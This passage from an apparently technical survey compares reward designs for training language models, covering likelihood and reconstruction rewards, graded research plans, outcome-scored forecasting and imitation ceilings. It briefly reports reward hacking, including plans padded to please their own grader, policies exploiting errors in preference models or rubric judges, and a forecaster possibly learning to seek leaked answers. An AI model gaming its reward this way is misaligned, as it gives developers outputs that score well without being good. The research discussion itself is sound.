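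On WritingBench's literature and arts requests, fine-tuning raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 54.0 to 63.1. Training with plain confidence then brought it to 64.6, and the corrected reward brought it to 67.8. A model judge gave all these scores. Wang, Hou and colleagues also included a reference text in each GRPO group, so their training still relied partly on references. The results support the idea that predictable words can dominate a likelihood reward, but they don't show whether the correction would keep reasoning from collapsing when the answer is long.

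### Why the story planner kept planning

The most obvious difference between the Meta experiments and the chapter-planning ones is that Gurung and Lapata froze the model that predicted the chapter, so their policy could increase its reward only by writing a better plan, not through SFT alone. Freezing that model doesn't fully explain why the plans stayed long, because Xu and colleagues' model was also trained without an SFT term and still stopped reasoning when the reward was the total log-probability.

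The starting point may matter more, because untrained plans barely affected how predictable the real chapters were, so the planner had little to gain by shortening them. The original story reward also gave zero to every plan that failed to help, so shortening a harmful plan until it was harmless earned nothing. But the later contrastive reward, as Gurung and colleagues describe it, had no such floor, and the planner trained on it also kept writing long plans. Plans may also stay long because they can pull relevant details from thousands of tokens of story notes, while reasoning about a short theorem has no such notes to draw on. No experiment has tested any of these explanations.

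The studies also measured different things. Gurung and Lapata's readers judged finished chapters, while Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured only perplexity on long answers. Equal perplexity doesn't guarantee equally good writing. In the story experiments, readers disliked the chapters from the model fine-tuned on real chapters, though it had far less training data than Meta's models. Readers might find differences between the Meta models that don't show up in perplexity. Better reasoning probably wouldn't be the cause, because one of the models writes only a few tokens of reasoning.

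Researchers could settle the question by training two policies from the same starting model on the same chapters. One would write only plans for a frozen writer model, and the other would also learn to predict the chapter. Comparing the two, with readers judging the results, would show whether freezing the writer prevents the loss of reasoning and whether the reasoning improves the chapters.

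## Reconstructing expert decisions: research plans and forecasts

Most of the words in a chapter or a proof have little to do with the decisions behind them, which is one reason likelihood rewards work poorly on long texts. Some reconstruction tasks avoid this problem by hiding a decision or an outcome, such as the design of an experiment or the winner of an election, and scoring the policy's answer regardless of its wording. These tasks train judgment more directly than reconstructing prose does. But unlike with an election result, a policy can disagree with a researcher's decision and still be right.

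### Criteria extracted from papers

For their main training set, Goel and colleagues took 6,872 research goals from papers at NeurIPS and ICLR, two machine-learning conferences. Llama 4 Maverick, a language model from Meta, read each paper and wrote up to three candidate goals, each with 15 grading criteria and a summary of the paper's own solution. Claude 4 Sonnet picked the best candidate and cut its criteria to ten.

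The policy sees only the goal and writes a plan of at most 750 words. The grader also sees the criteria, the solution summary and seven general guidelines, such as that a plan should be specific, well justified and no more costly than necessary. A plan meets a criterion only if the relevant part violates none of the guidelines, so it can't get credit just by promising to be "scalable". The reward is

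reward = criteria met / 10 − penalty

where the penalty is 1 for a plan that is too long or badly formatted and 0 otherwise.

Twenty-five machine-learning experts compared plans from the trained 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with plans from the untrained one. Three experts judged each of 100 pairs, at 45 minutes per judgment, for a total of 225 hours. The experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70.0% (± 5.3 points) of judgments. All three agreed on 33 pairs, and they preferred the trained model's plan in 31 of those. Average usefulness scores differed less, at 7.31 out of 10 for the untrained model and 7.89 for the trained one.

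The trained plans did best on meeting the stated requirements (preferred in 77.1% of judgments), the research outcomes experts expected from them (73.4%), and soundness (72.5%). They did worse on clarity (43.7%) and feasibility (36.4%). The policy had learned to write thorough plans that asked for too much work, and more training would have made this worse. After about 120 steps, scores from the policy's own grader kept rising while scores from Claude stopped improving, and the plans filled with superfluous details. The researchers therefore used the model from step 100.

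They also trained separate copies on medical papers and on arXiv preprints from eight subjects. To test for transfer, they had three frontier models grade plans for goals from preprints posted after the policy's release. Averaging the scores over the eight subjects gives:

| Model | Criteria met on arXiv goals (%) |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.3 |
| Trained on arXiv preprints | 30.5 |
| Trained on machine-learning papers | 31.2 |
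| Trained on medical papers | 31.8 |

Training on the same kind of paper as the test gave no advantage. The medically trained model also beat the untrained one by 15% on machine-learning goals. This is hard to explain if the policy mainly learned what papers in a particular field usually contain, which supports the general-skill hypothesis. But the policy could also have learned what scores well with model graders in any field.

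A further test gives some reason to worry about that. When the same three models compared plans by overall preference, Claude chose the trained model's plan in only 29% of both the arXiv and the medical comparisons, while GPT-5 and Gemini chose it in 56% to 69%. Claude's choices deserve less weight because it had agreed with the human experts on only half of the machine-learning pairs, but no experts judged the plans outside machine learning.

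Experiments with a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, help separate the effects of the criteria and the guidelines:

| Qwen3-4B | Criteria met (%) |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 12.0 |
| SFT on the solution summaries | 3.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, general guidelines only | 20.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, paper's criteria only | 19.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, both | 29.7 |

SFT taught the model to copy the summaries' style, down to the opening word, but the model ignored requirements stated in the goal. The summaries were vague, so this is another weak control. More importantly, the general guidelines produced half of the full method's gain without the extracted criteria, so much of the improvement came from rewarding generally good plans rather than from recovering the researchers' decisions.

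Llama 3.1 8B also improved, from 4.9% to 18.5%, so the gains were not limited to Qwen models. Goel and colleagues suggest that the training may elicit planning abilities that the models already had. That would still be useful, but it would limit how much the method could improve a model.

### Anticipating a later paper's idea

*GIANTS* (He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy to guess a paper's central idea from the work it built on. The policy reads summaries of two earlier papers and proposes an idea that combines them. Gemini 2.5 Flash scores the proposal's similarity to the real paper's idea from 1 to 10, and this score is the reward. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on 10,335 papers about language processing published before July 2023. They tested it on 7,504 later papers in eight fields, with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge.

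The untrained model averaged 4.75, about the same as Gemini 3 Pro. The trained model scored 35% higher than Gemini 3 Pro and improved in every field, though it had trained on only one. SFT on the real ideas helped only slightly, even with reasoning written by a stronger model. The test papers are newer than the training examples, but many are older than Qwen3, which came out in April 2025, so the model might have read some of them in pretraining. That alone can't explain why the trained model beat the untrained one, but training could have made it better at recalling those papers.

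Ideas closer to the hidden paper aren't necessarily better, but human raters did find the trained model's ideas conceptually clearer. A model trained to predict which of two abstracts will get more citations also picked them in 68% of comparisons. This is useful evidence because that model didn't compare the ideas with the hidden paper, although citations partly measure popularity. Proposing ideas and anticipating them seem to be different skills. SciThinker-4B, which other researchers had trained to propose highly citable follow-up ideas, was much worse than the GIANTS model at anticipating real ones.

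A policy might also anticipate a different paper from the one its task came from. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, allow for this by scoring a proposal against the ten most similar papers published after a cutoff date and keeping the best match:

score = the highest similarity to any of the ten papers

The score is used for evaluation, and training uses supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. The training examples are 2,823 proposals, with reasoning, that language models reconstructed from 2024 papers. On 819 test questions from 2025 papers, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 63.0 to 69.7 out of 100.

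Experts then compared the trained model's proposals with ones derived from published papers, and each side won 25 times, with 10 ties. Both proposals answered the same question, taken from the published paper, so the result doesn't show that the model matches researchers at choosing what to study, which is a large part of the work. The untrained model scored 62.6 when it saw only the question, almost as high as when it also saw the earlier papers.

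Wang and colleagues also had a coding agent carry out two high-scoring proposals, with minor human help. One was a prompting method that improved accuracy on the MATH benchmark by 4.17%. Running the research is the most convincing test of a plan, but two selected successes don't show how often such proposals work.

### A sound experiment that the authors did not run

The choice of score matters a great deal in the earlier example of rewriting tool documentation, where the criterion for when to stop revising calls for comparing successive versions to avoid overfitting. Suppose a policy instead proposes an experiment that the authors never tried, in which a language model attempts tasks not used in the revisions after each new version, and the system stops when the success rate no longer rises. This is a sound way to catch overfitting, and arguably more direct than comparing versions.

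The next table compares that plan with two others, using invented scores. The last column shows what would happen if somebody built all three systems and tested the finished documentation.

| Plan | Similarity to the paper (1–10) | Criteria met | New tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' stopping rule, fully specified | 9 | 10 of 10 | 62% |
| Test on unused tasks, fully specified | 6 | 9 of 10 | 66% |
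| Authors' stopping rule, vaguely described | 7 | 4 of 10 | 55% |

The similarity score ranks the sound alternative last, below a vague plan that happens to name the right idea. Grading with extracted criteria is much fairer, because the alternative loses credit only for its stopping rule and the vague plan loses credit wherever it lacks detail.

But GRPO magnifies the small penalty that remains. If four rollouts use the authors' rule and earn 1.0, and four use the alternative and earn 0.9, their advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if the alternative had met no criteria.

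A broader criterion, such as "has a sound rule for when to stop", would remove the penalty. Whether a policy is penalized therefore depends heavily on how the extracting model words each criterion. The experts in Goel and colleagues' study rated 84% of the criteria as at least necessary for a good plan, so a policy could lose credit on some of the remaining 16% for reasonably disagreeing with them.

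Only scoring plans by their eventual results ranks the alternative first. This method would also rank the alternative last if the experiment failed, whatever the authors had done. Its drawback is that somebody would have to carry out the plan from every rollout.

Published papers are also a biased sample of researchers' choices. Imagine that 50 teams try a technique, it works for five of them, and only those five publish. A policy trained on the papers learns from five successes and no failures, so it will propose the technique far more often than the evidence justifies. The papers also leave out most of the plans their authors considered and rejected.

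Training sets are filtered further. He-Yueya and colleagues kept only papers with at least two citations, and when several papers built on the same pair of earlier ones, they kept the most cited. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their score favors mainstream or incremental directions and can be unfair to a strong idea that nobody later published. Even their more lenient target is still a forecast of what researchers will publish, which depends on fashion and funding as well as on what works.

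### Forecasts with the outcome withheld

Forecasts can be scored against real outcomes without running an experiment for each rollout. A program takes a question whose outcome is already known, hides the answer, and gives the policy only information from before the outcome. If most commentators give a candidate a 5% chance, the policy gives her 40%, and she wins, the policy gets a higher reward than it would have by copying the commentators. The reward therefore doesn't limit the policy to the level of human forecasters. It also covers failures, because a forecast that a bill will pass can be scored even if the bill fails.

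Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, use the negative Brier score as the reward:

reward = −(p − y)²

where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. This is a proper scoring rule, meaning that an honest probability earns the most on average. For an event with a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% earns −0.21 on average, 50% earns −0.25 and 100% earns −0.30. Any single outcome is still partly luck, so the policy needs many questions to learn from.

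GRPO's division by the standard deviation breaks this property. Suppose an event has a 10% chance and the rollouts' forecasts cluster around 10%. A small change in the forecast affects the reward nine times as much if the event happens as if it doesn't, because the slope of the Brier score is 1.8 in one case and 0.2 in the other. Dividing by the standard deviation removes that difference, so the rare large losses no longer offset the frequent small gains. According to a formula from Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, the update for a large group then favors a forecast of

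(0.1/1.8) / (0.1/1.8 + 0.9/0.2) = 1.2%

and as forecasts fall, the same effect pushes them further toward zero.

Turtel and colleagues found that 39.3% of forecasts were within ten points of 0% or 100% with standard GRPO, compared with 7.9% when they left out the division. One model gave a 0% chance that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" 20 times at a press event. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes extreme forecasts as a likely sign that a model isn't searching and reasoning properly, but the training algorithm can also produce them.

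Free-form questions need a somewhat different reward. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) have the policy name an answer, such as the next prime minister of Ukraine, and state its confidence q. The reward is 1 − (1 − q)² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one. If the best guess has a 10% chance of being right, giving it with an honest confidence of 0.1 earns only 0.01 on average, so the policy gains little by guessing. It answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Adding 1 to the reward for every correct answer raised the average reward for that guess to 0.11 and cut "Unknown" answers to about 4%. Because the bonus doesn't depend on q, stating honest confidence still maximizes the expected reward for any given answer.

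### Keeping the answer hidden

A forecasting policy can answer correctly without predicting anything if its input contains information from after the event, and this can go unnoticed. Search engines can return such information because websites update old articles. Chandak and colleagues instead used fixed monthly snapshots of the news and gave the policy nothing from the last month before each outcome. They also generated the questions from news articles, and over 40% of the selected questions contained the answer. They rewrote or removed these questions. When they skipped this step, training made the model worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for the leaked answer.

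Turtel and colleagues trained on questions in chronological order and used each one only once, because models that saw a question again learned its outcome instead of how to forecast it. To prevent a subtler leak in the test set, they kept only questions whose original closing date had passed. A question such as "Will X happen before December?" can resolve early only if X happens, so including questions that resolved before their closing date would have overrepresented events that occurred.

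*Do Your Own Research* (2026) also hides market prices from the policy during training. Otherwise, the policy could score well by copying the crowd, which would bring imitation back into a task meant to avoid it.

### How much forecasting improved

| | Turtel and colleagues | Chandak and colleagues | Ye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 10,000 prediction-market questions and 100,000 generated ones | About 52,000 questions from news and 2,000 from a forecasting site | 1,028 prediction-market events, with forecasts on several dates |
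| Model size | 14 billion parameters | 8 billion | 106 billion |
| Test | 1,265 questions | 302 questions, May to August 2025 | 230 events, March to May 2026 |
| Result | Brier score from 0.215 to 0.190 | Better Brier score than the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS | Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626 |

Lower Brier scores are better. Those in the last column are higher partly because many events had several possible outcomes, and the score adds up the errors on all of them. Giving every outcome the same probability would have scored 0.771.

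Turtel and colleagues' model scored better than OpenAI's o1 (0.202) but worse than the market (0.151). The model's score combines seven forecasts per question, which probably helped. Without combining forecasts, and with only the 10,000 market questions, the best training method scored 0.199.

In Ye and colleagues' experiment, the policy finds its own evidence by searching a dated news archive. All the training events took place after the starting model's release, so the model can't have memorized their outcomes in pretraining. Ye and colleagues swapped evidence between models to test where the improvement came from, and found that training had improved both the policy's searches and the probabilities it estimated from the results.

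Some of the skill carries over to other tasks. After forecasting training, Chandak and colleagues' model was better calibrated (its stated confidence matched its accuracy more closely) on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, and on the GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro exams. None of these tests involves predicting the future, so the model seems to have learned something general about judging its own uncertainty. But even within forecasting, training only on free-form questions didn't improve the model's yes-or-no forecasts. According to *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), nobody has yet tested whether forecasters trained on news questions do well in expert tournaments or with real money.

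Better calibration should help with advice and research planning, where it is useful to know what might go wrong. However, Chandak and colleagues leave out long-form forecasts because it is unclear how to grade them. Forecasting is also only part of making a decision. A model might correctly give a new bridge an 80% chance of approval without learning anything about whether the town should build it.

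## Does human-written text cap what the model can learn?

Election results can teach a policy to forecast better than the commentators it reads, but a novel or a research paper offers no such correction. A person wrote the withheld text, and the scorer treats it as the best possible answer. The argument for an imitation ceiling starts there:

- The reward is highest when the policy matches the human text.
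- Human text is only as good as its authors.
- Training moves the policy toward the highest reward.
- So the policy can't learn to surpass the text.

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, accept that imitating people produces competent performance on many tasks, but argue that it probably can't produce superhuman intelligence on many important ones, because new theorems, technologies and breakthroughs are not in any existing text. Imitation also passes on mistakes. A model trained on expert answers from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events through spirits. People moved past such ideas by running experiments, and Silver and Sutton argue that an AI system that doesn't test its ideas against the world becomes an "echo chamber" of existing knowledge.

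Their criticism covers training a model to match expert answers as well as to copy expert reasoning, so it applies to reconstruction rewards. (Their phrase "impenetrable ceiling" refers instead to human raters who judge an action without seeing its results.) They recommend rewards based on measured consequences, such as exam results for a tutoring system. One of their examples is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a formal proof system. This is good evidence that a model can go beyond human examples when something can check its work, but much weaker evidence that it can't do so otherwise.

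### What the reward pays for

Suppose that authors continue a certain kind of scene in one of three ways, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that a policy chooses the same three continuations with probabilities a, b and c. On average, a match reward pays

0.5a + 0.3b + 0.2c

Moving probability from either rarer continuation to the most common one always raises this total, so the best policy has a = 1 and never produces the other two.

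On average, a log-likelihood reward pays

0.5 log a + 0.3 log b + 0.2 log c

Adding a little probability to a continuation raises this total in proportion to its ratio, which is 0.5/a, 0.3/b or 0.2/c. If the ratios differ, shifting probability toward the continuation with the largest ratio raises the total. The ratios are equal only when a, b and c are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the best policy reproduces the authors' spread.

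Now add a fourth continuation that is better than all three but that none of the authors would write.

| What the policy writes | Match reward | Log-likelihood reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest continuation | 0.50 | −∞ |
| The authors' spread | 0.38 | −1.03 |
| All three equally often | 0.33 | −1.10 |
| The authors' spread 90% of the time, the better continuation 10% | 0.34 | −1.14 |
| Always the better continuation | 0 | −∞ |

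As with RPT and RLP, the match reward favors uniformity and the log-likelihood reward favors variety, but only as much variety as the authors already have. Neither rewards a continuation for being better than what the authors wrote. Even if one author in a thousand did write the better continuation, always choosing it would give an average match reward of 0.001. The chapter-planning reward has the same problem, because a plan for a better but different chapter would make the real one harder to predict.

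The argument's premise about the reward is therefore correct, but a ceiling only matters to a policy that is close to it. Gurung and Lapata's model wrote so much worse than the novelists that it could have improved a lot just by becoming more like them. Training also stops well short of the highest possible reward, so for small models the imitation ceiling is mostly a future concern.

### Predicting people can be harder than being them

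The premise that human text is only as good as its authors is more doubtful. Eliezer Yudkowsky challenges it in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) by imagining a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. Whoever wrote the entry "8633, 89, 97" only had to pick two primes and multiply them. A model that predicts the entry from left to right has to factor 8633, which is harder, and for very large primes no known method would be fast enough.

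Ordinary text can also be harder to predict than to write. The results section of a scientific paper reports an outcome that the researchers may not have been able to predict. A person may spend days revising a paragraph that a model has to predict in one pass. Predicting a mistake also takes different abilities from making one. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who knows a person well enough to guess which errors that person will make, and who can play the part accurately without being as error-prone herself.

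This refutes the claim that predicting text never requires abilities its writers lack, but it doesn't show that models acquire those abilities. Some commenters doubted that real models, with limited size and training data, could predict so well. Others objected to Yudkowsky's statement that the prediction task is harder than being a human, because people also predict their surroundings and could always do it better. Yudkowsky replied that he meant only to rebut the argument that training on human text can't make a model smarter than the people who wrote it, and read that way, his point stands.

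Many of his examples don't carry over well to reconstruction rewards for prose, though. A model can work out a factorization from the product, but a novelist's choice between two good endings may depend on a childhood memory that isn't in the text. Predicting the choice better would then require knowing more about the novelist, which wouldn't help the policy write a better ending. The actress comparison also suggests a problem, because a model that could write better than the author would still earn the highest reward by writing like the author. Its superior ability could remain hidden until something other than the reconstruction reward elicited it.

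### When a model beats the players it learned from

Chess is a clear test of whether a model can outperform its sources, because ratings measure skill directly. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with 50 million parameters to predict the next character in records of human games from Lichess, an online chess site. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. The models were never shown a board or the rules, and were not rewarded for winning. Each then played 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish.

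The result depended on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model samples. At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move as often as it predicts a human would. Near 0, it almost always plays the move it considers most likely. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. A player with a 500-point advantage is expected to score about 95% of the points. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

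The three continuations from before show why temperature matters. Suppose they are chess moves, and the most common one is good while the other two are blunders. A model that samples in proportion to human play chooses the good move 50% of the time. A model that always chooses the most common move is right every time, because it effectively takes a majority vote among the players. But if the most common move is a blunder and the good move has a probability of 0.2, always choosing the most common move lowers the success rate from 20% to zero.

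Zhang and colleagues prove that a model that reproduces the spread of human choices can't beat its best source, assuming that every source is equally likely to have produced each example. The model's average score is then the average of the sources' scores, which can't exceed the highest of them. Sampling at low temperature removes this limit, but it helps only if the most popular choice is better than what any individual would choose.

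In the chess games, most of the benefit of lowering the sampling temperature came from a few positions. For the model trained on the weakest players, lowering it from 1 to 0.001 raised Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning after a move by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players usually make reasonable moves but blunder in different ways.

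The model trained on players up to 1500 may have done no better than its sources because their moves in common positions were less varied than those of the weaker groups. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated one who does. A simpler explanation could be that the model is too small to learn to play much above 1500 from game records alone. Zhang and colleagues also point out that removing errors isn't evidence that a model can find solutions human experts couldn't.

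### Pooling knowledge from different authors

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed up with *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, which distinguishes removing scattered errors from two other ways a model can surpass its sources. They built a large set of facts about fictional people and places, gave simulated experts different parts of it, and fine-tuned the small language model GPT-2 on what the experts wrote.

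When 100 experts each knew a random 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly at low temperature. On a typical question, about 20 experts agreed on the right answer, while the other 80 gave many different wrong answers. At a temperature of 1, the model's accuracy was close to the experts' 20%.

A model can also benefit when people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 30% in the other's. On an even mix of questions, each scores 60%. If the specialist wrote 90% of the text in each field, a model that simply reproduces the spread scores

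0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% = 84%

The model beats both authors without any voting. The proof by Zhang and colleagues doesn't apply here because the two authors are no longer equally likely to have written about each topic.

The model might also combine facts that no single expert knows all of. For example, one expert might know which town a person was born in, and another might know which river runs through that town. Abreu and colleagues argue that a model can name the river in the person's birthplace if learning the two facts and how to combine them is simpler than memorizing every combination.

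These results make it likely that a model can outperform at least some of the authors it learns from. How far this applies to writing depends on the kind of mistake. Different novelists make different continuity errors, so a policy trained on many novels could become more consistent than most of their authors. But if most thriller writers end a chapter on a threat, following the majority strengthens that shared convention.

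An exact-match reward builds in the majority vote that helped the chess models, while a log-likelihood reward leaves the voting to the sampling settings. The exact-match reward therefore does more to remove errors, but it is also more dangerous to originality. Uniformity does little harm in chess when the popular move is good, but it would be a problem if a model gave every novel the same popular ending.

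### Reasoning that the text doesn't contain

Even where the reward favors only human text, anyone arguing for a cap still has to show that the policy can't use what it learned for anything else. Chess students often cover up a master's next move and try to guess it. They get credit only for finding the master's move, but the practice teaches them to calculate several moves ahead. A student can later use this skill to find a better move than the master did.

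A reconstruction policy could learn in the same way, because training reinforces reasoning that the text leaves out. For example, the policy might learn to infer that a character dreads what is in a letter. If a user then asked for the most surprising thing she might plausibly do, the policy might have her mail the letter back unopened. The reconstruction reward would have penalized that answer during training, even though it also reinforced the reasoning behind it.

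For a model to surpass the human text it learned from, the skill it learns has to be general enough, and someone has to ask for something other than the most likely continuation. Research on imitation in robotics and games shows that the second condition matters. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, says people are often confused about how an agent trained only to mimic an expert could outperform that expert. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) presents a method that can outperform the expert, but it rewards the agent for exploring unfamiliar situations as well as for matching the demonstrations. The paper acknowledges that the method's success depends partly on tasks where seeking novelty also earns a high score. Fiction isn't reliably such a task, since a story can be unlike any other and still be bad.

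The main reconstruction experiments have not directly tested whether a policy can surpass the writers it learns from this way. In the closest result, proposals from Wang, Jiang and colleagues' model tied with published research ideas, but that model was trained with supervised fine-tuning rather than a reconstruction reward.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or sharpen them?

Another objection is that reinforcement learning may only make a model's existing reasoning more reliable, in which case what the base model learned from human text may still set the limit.

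Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made the best-known case for this view. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 measures reliability, and pass@256 roughly measures which problems are within the model's reach. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with verifiable rewards on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

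| Training steps | pass@1 (%) | pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Training almost tripled the model's accuracy on a single attempt, but the trained model solved about 43 fewer problems than the base model when each had 256 tries. The pattern was similar for other models, for code and for problems with images. On the 2024 AIME competition, the base model solved 23 of 30 problems at least once and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

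Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to 25 very hard GSM8K problems and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. The evidence that training narrows the range of problems a model can solve is weaker. In their comparison of six algorithms, pass@256 ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, and three of the six scored slightly above the base model. Pass@256 declined clearly when they kept training with GRPO.

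*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found the same thing on a smaller scale. It examined 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterward. The untrained model solved each of them within 64 attempts. The paper also reports that 2,000 additional training steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, which it describes as a modest but real gain in reasoning.

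Sharpening can be very useful even when it adds no new ability. A model that solves a problem on 2% of attempts has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries, so the problem is already within reach as measured by pass@256. But few people would read 256 essays to find the good one, so a model that wrote it on the first try would be much more valuable. Whether reconstruction rewards provide this benefit depends on whether they favor good essays or just typical ones.

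What a model can learn also depends on what the reward measures. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) compared training that only sharpens a model, making its already likely outputs more likely, with training that also rewards success on the task. On mathematics, with three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, sharpening alone was unstable and brought limited gains, while the task reward brought larger and more reliable ones. A reconstruction reward does more than sharpen, because it can favor real text that the model had rated unlikely. This outside information is about what an author wrote, though, not about what works.

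### Evidence that training can add something new

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks that the starting model couldn't do at all. They created a new programming language based on a puzzle game about sorting robots, so no model could have seen solutions in pretraining. On one family of puzzles, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved none of 100 test problems in 128 attempts each. Those 12,800 failures suggest that its average success rate was below about 1 in 4,000.

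Ordinary pass-or-fail training didn't improve the model, because every attempt earned zero reward. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for the share of test cases that a program passed. This alone didn't teach the model to write complete solutions, but it gave the model a better starting point. When they switched back to the pass-or-fail reward, the model still solved fewer than 1% of puzzles for about 450 steps. Then it improved abruptly and eventually solved all of them.

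This is hard to describe as mere sharpening, even if the starting model's chance of success was not exactly zero. A likelihood reward also gives partial credit, so it might help a policy begin to learn a task it can't yet do. But the decisive stage in this experiment ran complete programs against tests, which accept any program that works, including one no human would write, while a reconstruction reward gives credit only for what resembles the human solution or makes it easier to predict. Transfer was also limited. In other tasks, which involved simulating bouncing balls, the trained models handled harder versions and new combinations of familiar features but still struggled when a problem needed a different kind of solution.

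Other experiments test whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes a study by Yuan and colleagues in which models learned two functions, f and g, separately. Reinforcement learning then taught them to compute f(g(x)), which the earlier training had left out. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) similarly found that reinforcement learning gave a model an advantage over its starting version that persisted up to 512 attempts, if the model had already mastered the separate skills. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports a conflicting result. Its models could solve the individual parts, but reinforcement learning taught them to solve longer chains only if the earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part problems.

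Qu suggests that the disagreement comes from differences between starting models. Reinforcement learning can make a complete solution more common if the model already produces it sometimes, but a model that has the separate skills and never combines them successfully gets no reward to learn from. In Qu's experiments with three small models, some could carry out every step reliably but didn't improve, because no complete solution appeared during training. A modest amount of supervised practice in combining skills made reinforcement learning effective.

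The same could be true of fiction. A model may know how to track what each character knows and how to plant a clue, but rarely do both in one story. A reward for predicting mystery novels might teach it to combine these skills, and it could then plot a mystery that none of the novelists thought of. This is a guess, since all the experiments on combining skills used problems with checkable answers.

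Supervised training can also add abilities. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning outperformed its base model however many attempts each was given, unlike the models trained with reinforcement learning. Training on that text extended what the model could do, while rewarding correct answers mostly made it more reliable. The source of the text matters more than whether the training counts as imitation, and ordinary documents rarely include reasoning like the stronger model's.

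### The version of the argument that survives

A policy can learn to surpass human text. It can avoid errors that individual authors make, combine knowledge that no one author has, and use reasoning learned from prediction for other purposes. But once it writes as well as the people who wrote its training documents, a reconstruction reward gives it no incentive to write better and penalizes most changes that would improve its writing.

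This narrower ceiling matters least when the best answer is also the most common one, as with simple facts and consistent details. It matters most when authors share a habit or the best choice is rare, as with plots, metaphors and research directions. It disappears when the withheld text records an outcome that its author didn't choose, such as an election result.

The claim could be tested for writing with an experiment like the chess one. Researchers could train a policy to reconstruct only stories by amateur writers, then have readers compare its new stories with the amateurs' own. If readers preferred the policy's stories only when they were sampled at low temperature, the policy would probably have learned to avoid scattered mistakes. If they also preferred stories that departed from what the amateurs usually write, the policy would have learned something that was never directly rewarded.

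## Reconstruction against preference models and rubric judges

A preference model or a rubric judge can reward a policy for writing better than the author, which a reconstruction reward can't do. For example, either one could score the version in which the letter goes into the piano above the published version. But the reward then depends on another model's estimate of quality, and the policy can learn to exploit mistakes in that estimate.

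| Reward | What earns it | What the developer needs | Where it applies | What heavy training tends to produce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to a reference | Resembling one good text | A good text for every prompt | Tasks with existing good answers | Typical work, since good alternatives earn little |
| Preference model | A high predicted rating | Thousands of comparisons | Tasks similar to those in the comparisons | Whatever the model overrates, such as length |
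| Rubric judge | Meeting written criteria | Criteria, and a capable judge to read every rollout | Most tasks whose qualities somebody can describe | Work that meets the criteria without being good |

### What each reward costs

A preference model is expensive mainly because of the comparisons needed to train it. In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) built one for stories from over 4,000 pairs labeled by professional screenwriters. Collecting many more expert labels would have cost too much, so they added pairs on which several frontier models agreed whichever story they read first. The finished model agreed with human judgments 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

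A rubric judge needs no labeled pairs, but running it on every rollout costs money. In *POLARIS*, which trains a small model to write stories, judging one training run cost about $60, on top of roughly $400 for computing.

References cost little if they already exist, and comparing texts by word overlap takes almost no time. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, found that the overlap metric BLEU could score answers up to 48 times faster than an 8-billion-parameter preference model. Faster scoring shortens training only slightly, because generating answers takes far longer than scoring them. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, measured 121.6 seconds per training step with random rewards, 122.4 with BLEU and 131.6 with a preference model, so BLEU took about 7% less time than the preference model. Not having to collect preference comparisons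 saves more than the faster scoring does.

### Can word overlap replace a preference model?

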